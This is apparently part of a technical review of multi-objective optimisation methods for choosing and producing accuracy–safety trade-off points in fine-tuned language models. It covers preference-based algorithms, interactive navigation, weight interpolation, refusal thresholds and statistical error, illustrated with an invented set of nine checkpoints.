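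With two objectives, the ordinary algorithms did well. NSGA-III and MOEA/D easily covered the whole front, including the preferred region, although IBEA missed parts of the front on three problems. The preference-based algorithms often found solutions slightly to one side of the preferred region. Some of them did better at finding the single solution closest to the target, which matters more to someone who will use only one.

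The better preference-based algorithms took the lead once there were three or more objectives. An ordinary algorithm spreads its solutions thinly over the larger front, so few fall in any particular region.

How an algorithm used the target made a large difference.

| Algorithm | How it uses the target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| R-NSGA-II | Favours undominated candidates at a short distance from the target | Among the best three |
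| PBEA | Builds an achievement function into its measure of quality | Among the best three, especially with many objectives, but its region was very narrow |
| MOEA/D-NUMS | Fixes a set of search directions bunched around the target | Among the best three, with 59 first places, but tended to miss the ends of the front |
| r-NSGA-II | Lets a candidate near the target count as dominating one further away | Among the worst three |
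| g-NSGA-II | Favours candidates that meet every target value or none | Among the worst three, with little guidance beyond two objectives |
| RMEAD2 | Keeps moving its search directions towards the region as the population changes | Among the worst three |

In most cases, g-NSGA-II and RMEAD2 did worse than algorithms given no preference information. g-NSGA-II had particular trouble when the target was exactly on the front, because its rule then rejects every other point on the front, including the target's close neighbours. The best three algorithms belong to different families, which suggests that how an algorithm measures closeness to a target matters more than which family it belongs to.

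The researchers then tried unreasonable targets. On a two-objective problem where lower scores are better, they used (0.1, 0.1), which is out of reach, and (0.9, 0.9), which is easy to beat. R-NSGA-II and PBEA worked with both targets. The solutions from r-NSGA-II and MOEA/D-NUMS were on the front, but some were in the wrong part of it. Those from g-NSGA-II were spread over almost the whole front.

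The algorithms did worse on a three-objective problem with a target of −0.2 on every objective, which is better than the ideal point. Only MOEA/D-NUMS behaved as expected. PBEA and g-NSGA-II reverted to covering the whole front, and the other three ended up somewhere along its edge. With any of these five, a decision maker who asked for the best value on every objective would have received either no guidance or an arbitrary extreme.

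#### Three rounds of revised targets

One remedy for a bad target is to ask for a new one during the search. Li and colleagues tried this on a portfolio problem, using stock data for 58 companies listed in Shenzhen. The objectives were a high average return, a low variance and a high skewness, which favours occasional large gains over occasional large losses. An imaginary investor could set a target three times during a search of about 5,500 evaluations.

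The investor's first target was greedy and turned out to be far out of reach. With that target, the preference-based algorithms produced much the same portfolios as their ordinary counterparts. After the investor chose a more modest target, R-NSGA-II and PBEA came much closer to it. Some of their portfolios dominated it, which showed that the investor could aim higher on some objectives. Both algorithms also came close to the third target, which lay almost on the front.

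MOEA/D-NUMS did very well on the artificial problems but badly here. The researchers suspect that the very different scales of the three objectives caused this. NSGA-III and IBEA barely changed their solutions between the second and third targets but still scored well, because they already covered the front and the new target was close to it.

A five-objective version, which added measures of extreme events and trading activity, gave broadly similar results. In both versions, the scores jumped after the investor revised the target. Part of the jump came from a change in how quality was measured, because the measure depends on the target. The test shows that some algorithms can follow a changing preference, but because the researchers wrote the investor's responses themselves, it doesn't show that real investors revise their targets sensibly.

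Li and colleagues gave R-NSGA-II and PBEA many targets, spread evenly over the whole front, on problems with up to 100 objectives. R-NSGA-II was among the most competitive algorithms on a measure of how close solutions came to the front, though it spread them unevenly. A team that has built a search around targets can therefore use the same software to report either a region or the whole front.

For a team that measures only accuracy and safety, these results support searching the whole front and asking for preferences afterwards. Guidance from the decision maker becomes more valuable if the team also measures cost, speed, bias and safety on several separate subjects. The numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuning, because these algorithms evaluated thousands of candidates that each took little compute to evaluate, while each point on a fine-tuning front may need its own training run.

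### Waiting and anchoring

Kok, in *Tradeoff Information in Interactive Multiobjective Linear Programming Methods*, says the crucial assumption of interactive methods is that a decision maker exists and can provide information about preferences. A committee that meets once a month, for example, will struggle to answer a question after every training run.

Even a decision maker who is willing to guide the search may have to wait at each step. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Ojalehto, 2018) revisits the design of a wastewater treatment plant with five objectives, including the nitrogen left in the water and the electricity used. In an earlier study, the engineer Kristian Sahlstedt had used an interactive method, NIMBUS. At each step, he said which objectives he wanted to improve, which could stay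 the same and which he would allow to get worse, and the computer searched for a design that fitted. One simulation took about 11 seconds, but each step needed so many that he waited more than half an hour for a result.

Hartikainen and Ojalehto computed a set of undominated designs beforehand and filled the gaps between them by interpolation. Sahlstedt could then explore the approximate front quickly, and they needed the slow simulator only to find a real design close to the one he chose. If he didn't like the real design, they could add it to the set and start again.

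Interpolation can overestimate performance, as the nine checkpoints show. If the team had trained B and D but not C, a straight line between them would predict 94.3% safe answers at 66% accuracy, but C, the checkpoint the team would actually get, has 93%. A customer who required at least 94% safe answers would have chosen a model that the team could not deliver. Hartikainen and Ojalehto warn that their approximation may be inaccurate where the front has gaps.

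A further difficulty is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. A hospital that starts at A must give up some safety to move to any other checkpoint, and one that starts at G must give up some accuracy. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so the hospital may stay near its starting point, and whoever chose that point would then have influenced the result.

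#### Starting from a bad point

The NAUTILUS methods avoid this by starting somewhere worse than every option on the front. *NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the analyst computes an approximation of the front before involving the decision maker. The decision maker then starts at the nadir point, or another bad point, and gives a target that sets the direction of travel. The current point moves gradually towards the front, improving on every objective. The screen shows the range of values still reachable on each objective. An option is reachable if it dominates the current point.

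Suppose the hospital starts at the nadir point of the invented set and its target leads towards D.

| Progress towards D | Current point (accuracy, safety) | Still reachable | Accuracy range | Safety range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52, 66 | A to G | 52 to 77 | 66 to 98 |
| A quarter | 56.75, 72.5 | B to F | 60 to 76 | 78 to 97 |
| Half | 61.5, 79 | C, D, E | 66 to 74 | 86 to 93 |
| Three-quarters | 66.25, 85.5 | D, E | 71 to 74 | 86 to 92 |
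| End | 71, 92 | D | 71 | 92 |

Both scores rise at every stage, so the hospital never has to accept a worse score than it already has. Halfway along, it can still turn towards E and improve both scores. It can also change its speed, set limits on the result, or go back to an earlier point.

The hospital still gives up possibilities along the way. By the halfway stage, it can no longer have 98% safety or 77% accuracy without going back. NAUTILUS Navigator shows this as a shrinking range, which may well feel less painful than a falling score. It is less clear that this leads to a better choice. Ruiz and colleagues observe that people who have just seen a very poor solution are more easily satisfied by a somewhat better one, which could also make them settle too soon. The case for the method rests on earlier psychological research on losses and stress, and the paper demonstrates the software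 on an example problem.

NAUTILUS Navigator also doesn't fit neatly into one of the three orders, because the decision maker develops preferences interactively but starts after the search has finished. It lets people explore a front without waiting, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce one. A team that has already trained its checkpoints could use it immediately.

### Starting from what is known about the user

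Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it on several objectives, divide the problem slightly differently, by what is known about the user's utility function. This function combines all the scores into one number for how much the user values the result. A weighted sum is the simplest example.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, by Roijers and colleagues, distinguishes three situations, two of which match the a priori and a posteriori orders. In the a priori case, the weights are known before training, so the team can combine the objectives and train a single system. The a posteriori case matches the decision-support scenario, in which nobody can put the user's values into numbers.

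The remaining situation, unknown weights, doesn't fit neatly into before, during or after. The user's values will be fully known when the system goes into use, but not while it is being trained. The survey's example is a public transport system that must balance passengers' time against pollution, where operators have to buy pollution credits at a changing price. Each day's price determines the weights, and a computer can select the right plan without anyone looking at a front. A firm whose insurer charged it for each unsafe answer, at a rate that varied from month to month, could choose among its checkpoints in the same way.

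Hayes and colleagues later extended the list to include interactive decision support, users whose preferences change over time, and users who review a deployed system and ask for an adjustment. They recommend a utility-based approach, which means choosing which options to produce based on what is known about the user and how the system will be used, instead of assuming that everyone needs the Pareto front.

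With the nine checkpoints, this approach gives different sets for different users. If the user will certainly choose by weights, the team needs A, B, D, E, F and G, because no weights select C. If the user might apply a floor, the team also needs C. If the team knows that the user values a point of accuracy at between one and three points of safety, D and E are enough. This preferred region is much smaller than the front, and the user does not have to name a target or an exact weight.

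The approach depends on the team being right about the user's preferences. If a firm left out C because its customers had always used weights, it would poorly serve a new customer with a legal minimum of 93.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

In several recent interactive methods, the decision maker says which of two options is better, or picks a favourite from a few, instead of setting weights or targets. The software works out a preference from the answers. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, argue that such choices are much easier than rating each option numerically, especially if the ratings must be consistent. Their review includes a 2024 method that learns rules from options the decision maker has sorted into good and bad, and a 2025 method that combines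 many decision trees.

The number of questions matters because each one takes up the decision maker's time. For a finished set of seven checkpoints, six comparisons are enough to find the favourite of anyone who answers consistently. The hospital compares two checkpoints, keeps the one it prefers, and compares that with the next until it has gone through the set.

Three questions would be enough if a hospital's liking rose steadily along the front to a peak and then fell. It could compare D with E to learn which side of that gap the peak is on, then compare two neighbours on that side, and then two more if necessary. But this assumption, like any other that reduces the number of questions, can be false. Suppose the hospital values a point of accuracy at half a point of safety, so that D is its best choice. It prefers D to E, which eliminates E, F and G. It also prefers B to C, so the shortcut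 wrongly eliminates C and D. The last comparison, between A and B, leaves B as the recommendation. The error arises because C is worse for this hospital than either B or D.

During a search, the number of questions put to the decision maker depends on how often new options appear. *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO* (Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods for problems in which each evaluation takes a lot of resources. Both begin with a varied set of trials and ask the decision maker to choose a favourite from the front found so far. One method then creates new weights by multiplying each of the favourite's weights by a random number between 1 − η and 1 + η and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With η = 0.2, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 could shift no further than 0.6 and 0.4. A small η keeps the search near the favourite, while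 a larger one lets it reach more distant options that the decision maker might prefer.

The analyst also chooses how many new options to evaluate between questions. If a team has 12 training runs left, asking after every three means four questions, and asking after every six means two. With fewer questions, more runs may go into a region that the decision maker has already lost interest in. Heidari and colleagues tested their methods with a formula standing in for the decision maker. A formula gives consistent answers and never gets tired, so these tests provide little evidence about how many questions a real person would tolerate.

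Quadt and colleagues reduce the number of questions by choosing those whose answers are likely to be most informative, while favouring options that the decision maker may like. They note that many earlier methods choose questions at random or always ask about the current best option, which can leave the search stuck on a good solution when better ones exist. In their experiments, the new method was better than two recent alternatives at finding the most preferred solution, but the solutions in its final population were slightly worse on average.

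They are also concerned with accountability. In health care or defence, someone may have to explain why a decision maker's answers led to a particular choice, and many preference models are too complicated for that. Theirs is a decision tree, which splits the options by asking whether a score is above or below some value. For N comparisons, the quality of a possible split is

S = |(Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) / N|

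Z is 1 if the winner of a comparison is above the split and the loser is below it, −1 if they are the other way round, and 0 if both are on the same side. Suppose the hospital prefers D to F, C to G, B to E, and D to B. A split at 90% safety puts the winner above and the loser below in the first three pairs, but puts both D and B above, so S is 0.75. Among the checkpoints above 90% safety, the preference for D over B then supports a second split at, say, 65% accuracy. The tree now suggests that the hospital wants at least 90% safety and, given that, at least 65% accuracy. Of the undominated checkpoints, C and D meet both thresholds.

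An explanation of this kind is easy to check but can still be misleading. A first split at 72% accuracy separates the same three pairs, with the winner below the line each time, and also gives an S of 0.75. Taken literally, this split would mean that the hospital dislikes accurate models. On a two-objective front, the safest checkpoints are always the least accurate, so the team cannot distinguish a liking for safety from a dislike of accuracy using only comparisons between undominated checkpoints. The team can rule out the absurd reading by adding a constraint to the software that a higher score is never worse. With less familiar objectives, such as answer length or how often a model asks for clarification, the team may not know which direction the user prefers and would have to ask.

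## Producing the trade-off points for a fine-tuned model

The hospital can only choose among checkpoints that a team has produced, and producing them can take a lot of computing. Some methods need a separate training run for every point on the front. Others train a few models and mix them, or train one model and adjust a setting when it is in use. These methods need much less training, but each covers only a narrow set of possible models.

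### Sweeping a penalty or the mix of data

In a sweep, the team picks a setting that shifts the balance between task performance and safety, trains a model at each of several values, and measures the results. The setting is often the weight on a safety penalty or the share of safety examples in the training data. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes changing the data as the default way to control how often a model refuses. Developers train several models on data with different proportions of refusals until one refuses at the right rate. This is expensive, and customers who want different rates may each need a new model.

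Each attempt at another point takes a full training run, which may produce nothing new. Suppose that training with a given weight always produced whichever of the nine checkpoints had the best weighted sum of scores, and that the team tried eleven weights on accuracy, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The first two runs would produce A, the next two B, and the next three D. A weight of 0.7 would give E, 0.8 a tie between E and F, 0.9 F, and 1 G. The eleven runs would therefore produce six different checkpoints. The team would never find C, however closely it spaced the weights, because C is unsupported.

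Sweeping a floor avoids that problem. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models to maximize one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and traces a front by varying the harmlessness threshold. But a floor sweep can still miss a checkpoint. Safety floors of 90 and 94 would produce D and B but miss C, which scores 93.

### What a safety penalty guarantees

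Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse training that minimises a penalised loss:

L_task(θ) + λ L_safe(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the answers in the dataset. Developers often keep their original safety data private, so L_safe uses a substitute dataset.

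The safety gap, Gₛ, is the amount by which the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. The task gap, G_f, is the same quantity for the task data. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the safety gap. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, so a heavier penalty reduces it. The other parts depend on how much the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the original ones, and no penalty can remove them.

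Theorem 2 bounds the task gap:

G_f ≤ λ × (sum of p(x)D(x) over prompts x that occur in both datasets)

Here, p(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the substitute safety data, and D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two datasets' distributions of answers to x differ. Suppose 5% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the divergence on each of them is 2. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the bound is zero, so the penalty does not reduce task performance.

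The proof compares the trained model with an ideal model that gives the task's answers to task prompts and the safety data's answers to everything else. It therefore assumes one model can do both, which leaves out the kind of interference that Guo and colleagues blame for weakened refusals.

#### Are these fundamental limits?

Chen and colleagues write that their theory characterises the fundamental limits of the trade-off, but all four of their theorems give upper bounds, which guarantee that a loss will not exceed a certain value. To establish a fundamental limit, they would need a lower bound showing that no model can bring both losses below certain values. Theorem 2 comes closer to showing the opposite, because it describes a case where no capability is lost.

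The experiments show a trade-off, but it isn't clear that the trade-off involves safety. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on several task datasets with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As λ rose, the safety gap fell and the task gap grew. But the safety gap is only the loss on Orca, and a model could keep that loss low and still help with a crime. The curve is better evidence of how much general instruction-following a model retains.

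The direction of the curve also follows from the method. Take two penalties, λ₁ and a larger one, λ₂, and let the best models for each have task losses T₁ and T₂ and safety losses S₁ and S₂, both on the data used in training. Since each model is the best for its own penalty,

T₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁S₂ and T₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ can't be higher than S₁. The first inequality then shows that T₂ can't be lower than T₁. So if training works perfectly, a heavier penalty never makes safety worse or task performance better. A team learns from the sweep how far each loss moves.

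The size of that movement varied with the task data. Fine-tuning on code edits left the smallest task gap, while Alpaca, another set of general instructions, left a larger one. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to overlap, since code edits have little in common with Orca's prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but overlap in the theorem means identical prompts, whereas the experiment compares datasets on similar subjects that may differ in other ways.

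A second, more controlled comparison uses two versions of Alpaca with the same prompts but answers from different models. As a substitute for Orca, the version with GPT-4's answers always left a smaller safety gap than the one with an older OpenAI model's answers. Teams without the developer's safety data should therefore look for a substitute with similar answers as well as similar prompts.

### Limiting the distance from the original weights

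A team can also protect safety without any safety data, by keeping the fine-tuned weights θ close to the original weights θₛ. It requires ‖θ − θₛ‖ ≤ ε, where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and trains one model for each value of ε. Chen and colleagues give two more bounds for this method:

Gₛ(θ) ≤ Gₛ(θₛ) + Lε

G_f(θ) ≤ G_f(θₛ) − ‖g‖² / 2L′

In Theorem 3, L is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change near the original model. If safety is fragile there, L is large and the team needs a small ε. In Theorem 4, g measures how steeply the task loss falls at the starting point, and L′ limits how quickly that slope can change. This formula does not contain ε directly, but for a very small ε it can hold only if L′ is very large, because a model can improve very little when its weights can barely move.

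In the experiments, this method left a small safety gap but a larger task gap than the safety penalty did. Of the nine checkpoints, a team that used only tight limits might find A and B but would probably miss E, F and G.

Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks' weights changed a lot and the networks forgot little, and others did the reverse. The KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task explained 96%. In their experiments with language models, it explained 71%.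 A limit on weight change can therefore exclude good models whose weights have moved a long way but that still behave much as before.

### New skills against old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues also traced fronts for language models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. They measured new skill on held-out questions and old skill on six unrelated tests of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

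They trained dozens of models with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning, they varied the learning rate (five values), its schedule (two), the number of passes through the data (two) and the batch size (four), which allows 80 possible combinations. The settings listed for reinforcement learning allow only ten.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while leaving old skills almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting as it improved accuracy. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a large loss of old skills. Trying more settings can only improve the front a method achieves, so if the numbers of runs differed as much as the settings suggest, supervised fine-tuning did worse despite having an advantage. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general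 abilities but showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions after supervised fine-tuning.

The task alone did not determine either front. When the researchers used answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, the resulting model matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, they calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and supervised training on those labels did better than reinforcement learning. A team that is unhappy with its front may therefore gain more from changing its training data than from trying more learning rates.

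Shenfeld and colleagues drew the published curves by keeping every model within two accuracy points of the front and fitting a smooth function to the results of those models. Applied to task accuracy in the invented set, this rule would keep checkpoint I, which is one point less accurate than E, even though E dominates it. The fitted curve shows the general trend, but a decision maker's preferred point on it may not correspond to any actual model. None of the six tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning preserves safety equally well.

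### Is the method or the task responsible?

The same question arises about the straight downward line in Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The paper uses 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

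Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. In some runs he trained only for safety or only for helpfulness, in others for one and then the other, and in others for both together. He also varied how far each model could move from its starting point.

Models trained for safety and then helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained in the reverse order kept almost none of the helpfulness gain. Training for safety alone, or for both in either order, produced models towards the safe end of the line, so changing the order did not fill in the middle of the front.

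Three findings suggest that the tasks don't force this trade-off. First, an agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts can score 3 on both measures. Second, GPT-5.1, without this training, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one evaluator, while the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.39 and 2.25. Third, the two scores were almost uncorrelated in Plaut's training data (R² = 0.01). But these findings don't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to behave like GPT-5.1.

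The attempt to train for both objectives at once was also a weak test. Plaut ranked answers by the average of their two scores, so he tried only one weighting. He had 2,093 training pairs with one evaluator and 3,580 with the other, compared with more than 10,000 in every single-objective set. He made three passes through the smaller sets instead of one, but he acknowledges that this is no substitute for more data. He leaves open whether DPO, the amount of data or a real conflict between the objectives explains the result.

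Shenfeld and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect the training method. They tested SimPO, which, like DPO, learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, and its trade-off resembled that of supervised fine-tuning. Models that learned from their own answers forgot less. Plaut did not try training models on their own answers, and forgetting chemistry or common sense may not resemble losing caution with a patient's medicine. For now, the line shows what DPO achieved with these models and data, and a report that presents it to a decision maker should say so.

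### Mixing the weights of finished models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a much cheaper way to produce many points. The team trains one model for each objective, starting from the same pre-trained model, and then averages their weights. With two models, the mix is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a new model without further training, so adding a trade-off point only requires measuring that model's performance. The mixed model is the same size as the models it combines and runs at the same speed. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier method that averaged several fine-tuned versions of one model to improve accuracy.

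A small change to a neural network's weights can have complicated effects, so averaging weights won't necessarily work. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that each score of a mixed model is at least as high as the same mix of the original models' scores. The second is that the mixed models make up the Pareto front.

The first hypothesis sets only a low minimum for each mix. For an equal mix of A and G, that minimum is 64.5% accuracy and 82% safe answers, which C, D and E all dominate. A team could confirm the first hypothesis for every mix and still have a poor front, so the team also needs evidence for the second hypothesis.

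Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case where the models' weights stay close together, which is more likely when the models share a good pre-trained starting point. They note that interpolation fails for models trained from scratch. They add that better data or a better training algorithm could improve on any front found this way, so the second hypothesis only compares models produced by the same procedure.

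Their tests included summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the mixes with a sweep of separate training runs, each weighting the two rewards differently. Their version of hypervolume measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The mixes scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for the sweep, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186. The mixes therefore did about as well as the sweep while needing only two training runs. In several other tasks, however, the researchers compared the mixes with only a single run that weighted the rewards equally, which gives little evidence about the rest of the front. The scores also came from reward models, and a mix that does well on those could still fail on harmful prompts.

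Interpolation can only reach models on the straight line between two sets of weights, or in the flat region between three or more. Several newer methods are designed to choose better models to mix or to mix them more flexibly. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each of these models on a combination of rewards instead of just one. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) varies the proportions between the layers of the network and with the text being processed, and uses an evolutionary search to find good rules for setting them. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines mixing with guided decoding, which influences a model's word choice as it generates text. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies mixing to a different pair of objectives, alignment and calibration, where calibration means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

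#### Giving the preference to the model

Another approach is to train a single model that takes the preference as an input. *Evolutionary Soups* cites Panacea (2024) as an example. An operator could set the preference to 70% weight on safety and 30% on helpfulness, and later change it without retraining. As with interpolation, each new setting requires only a measurement.

A conditioned model may not cover the whole front, though. If its training treats the preference as weights in a weighted sum, training does not push the model towards unsupported trade-offs like C. The model may also respond poorly to combinations of weights that were rare in training. Because one set of parameters has to cover every trade-off, a specialised model might do better at any particular one. A team should therefore measure the model at the settings customers will use, rather than assume that a smooth change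 in the input produces a smooth change in behaviour.

### Setting a threshold at inference

Jain and colleagues showed how to adjust a model's refusals at inference, when the finished model answers requests. During training, they put a special marker before each refusal and a different one before each ordinary reply. The model learned to produce the appropriate marker first and then a matching answer. At inference, the operator sets a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the refusal marker appears only if the model gives it a probability above T. Lowering T makes the model refuse more often.

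The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. They tested it on 379 prompts it should answer and 1,000 it should refuse, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions, and requests for something the model couldn't do. They varied T to see how correct refusals traded off against mistaken ones. The marker gave a better trade-off when the training data also included harmless prompts that resembled the ones to refuse. A separate marker for each type of refusal lets an operator become stricter about dangerous requests without also refusing more incomplete questions.

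Each point on this curve takes very little compute to produce. With a single refusal marker, the threshold affects only how the reply starts. The team can generate two replies to each test prompt, one after each marker, record the refusal marker's probability, and use these to calculate the results for every threshold.

The quality of the curve depends on how well the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose a threshold on G turned half of its unsafe replies into refusals, but also made it refuse 4% of the task questions it would have got right. G would then have 73.9% accuracy and 83% safe answers, and E would dominate it. If the threshold caught three-quarters of the unsafe replies for the same loss of accuracy, the safety score would be 91.5%, and none of the nine checkpoints would dominate the result. However, a threshold can't improve G's maths, so the curve can't extend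 beyond 77% accuracy.

Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, use a separate classifier to estimate, partway through a reply, how likely the text so far is to be unsafe. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system inserts a hidden sentence that steers the model towards a safe reply. The classifier flagged most replies to successful attacks when the threshold was below 0.8, and few replies to normal tasks when it was above 0.2. Operators may therefore find any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 acceptable, and this wide range suggests that the classifier separated the two groups well, at least on the kinds of prompt the researchers tested.

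### How many runs a front needs

Plaut's experiments took roughly 400 GPU-days. He combined four models, five training sequences, two limits on movement, two sizes of parameter update, two evaluators and three random seeds, which makes 480 runs at about 20 GPU-hours each. Each point in his main results averages six runs, to reduce the effect of chance and of any one evaluator, so each point took about 120 GPU-hours.

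The number of runs needed for a new front depends on the number of objectives, m, and the spacing. If the team sweeps weights that add up to 1 in steps of 0.1, the number of combinations is

(10 + m − 1)! / (10! (m − 1)!)

If a team instead improves one of m objectives and tries ten minimum values for each of the others, it needs 10ᵐ⁻¹ runs. The table uses Plaut's figure of 20 GPU-hours per run. For interpolation, we assume that 19 of those hours are spent on training and one on measurement.

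| Objectives | Runs, sweeping weights | GPU-hours, sweeping weights | Runs, sweeping floors | GPU-hours, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 220 | 10 | 49 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,320 | 100 | 123 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 20,020 | 10,000 | 1,096 |

With five objectives, sweeping the weights takes about 834 GPU-days, or 5,005 if each point is the average of six runs. Interpolation needs only five training runs and spends nearly all of its GPU time measuring 1,001 mixes. If a thorough safety evaluation takes longer than an hour, much of the saving disappears.

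Targeting a preferred region reduces the number of runs by a larger share as the number of objectives grows. If the decision maker's preferences halve the range of floors worth trying on each objective, the floor sweep takes five runs instead of ten with two objectives (50% fewer), 25 instead of 100 with three (75% fewer), and 625 instead of 10,000 with five (94% fewer).

With two objectives, the team might do better to use the same number of runs to search a narrower range more closely. Suppose it can do nine runs, and each run finds the most accurate checkpoint, out of nine, that meets a given safety floor. Floors from 66 to 98 in steps of four produce G, F, E, D, B and A, with some repeats. If the hospital has said it needs at least 90% safe answers, the team can instead use floors from 90 to 98 in steps of one, which produce D, C, B and A. This search finds C, which the wider one missed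 and which is the best choice for a hospital that turns out to need 93%.

With the narrower sweep, the hospital could not see what it gives up by imposing its requirement unless the team added one run without a floor to produce G.

A team that doesn't yet know the hospital's preference could start by training one model for accuracy and one for safety, then mixing them. The mixes would give the hospital a rough front to react to with only two training runs, and the team could use the rest of its budget on the part that interests the hospital. If the mixes turn out badly, the hospital may be too pessimistic about what is possible, so the team should train at least one model to balance the two goals before asking for a preference.

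## Checking that the measured trade-off is real

Every percentage in the table of nine checkpoints is an estimate that depends on which prompts the team happened to use, how it decided whether a reply was safe, and which training settings it tried. Errors in any of these can put a checkpoint on the achieved front when it doesn't belong there, or make the conflict between accuracy and safety look worse than it is.

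### Sampling noise

Suppose the team tested each checkpoint on 500 harmful prompts. Another 500 of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. For a score s on n independent prompts, each marked safe or unsafe, it is

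√(s(1 − s) / n)

D's standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.21 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 89.6% to 94.4%. C's standard error is 1.14 points. If the team used separate prompts for the two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is √(1.21² + 1.14²), or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for C's one-point lead then runs from a deficit of 2.3 points to a lead of 4.3.

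C is on the front only because it scored one point higher than D on safety. If D is really at least as safe, it dominates C, because its five-point lead on accuracy is harder to attribute to chance. (With 1,000 task questions, the standard error of that lead is about two points.) A is in the same position relative to B, since it is one point safer and eight points less accurate. H may not be dominated, because it trails D by only two points on safety and three on accuracy.

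Branke (2023) points out in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* that noise can also mislead the decision maker even when the front includes all the right options. A hospital that requires 93% safe answers would choose C, whose true score is about as likely to be below 93 as above it. To be 95% confident of meeting the requirement, the hospital would need a measured score of about 94.7, so it would have to choose B instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) covers formal methods for such choices, which keep one risk below a limit while minimising another.

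The team can measure the difference between two checkpoints more precisely by giving both the same 500 prompts and comparing the replies prompt by prompt. Checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, and prompts where both replies are safe or both are unsafe add nothing to the difference. If C is safe and D unsafe on 15 prompts, and the reverse happens on 10, comparing by prompt reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.7 percentage points to 1.0.

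This is still not enough to separate C from D, and no other pattern of replies would be either. C leads by five prompts. The evidence for C is strongest if the two checkpoints disagree on exactly five prompts and C wins them all, but a fair coin gives the same result five times in a row one time in 16, and researchers usually want a probability below one in 20. A one-point lead would reach that threshold with about 5,300 separate prompts for each checkpoint, or with about 1,900 shared prompts if the checkpoints disagreed on 5% of them.

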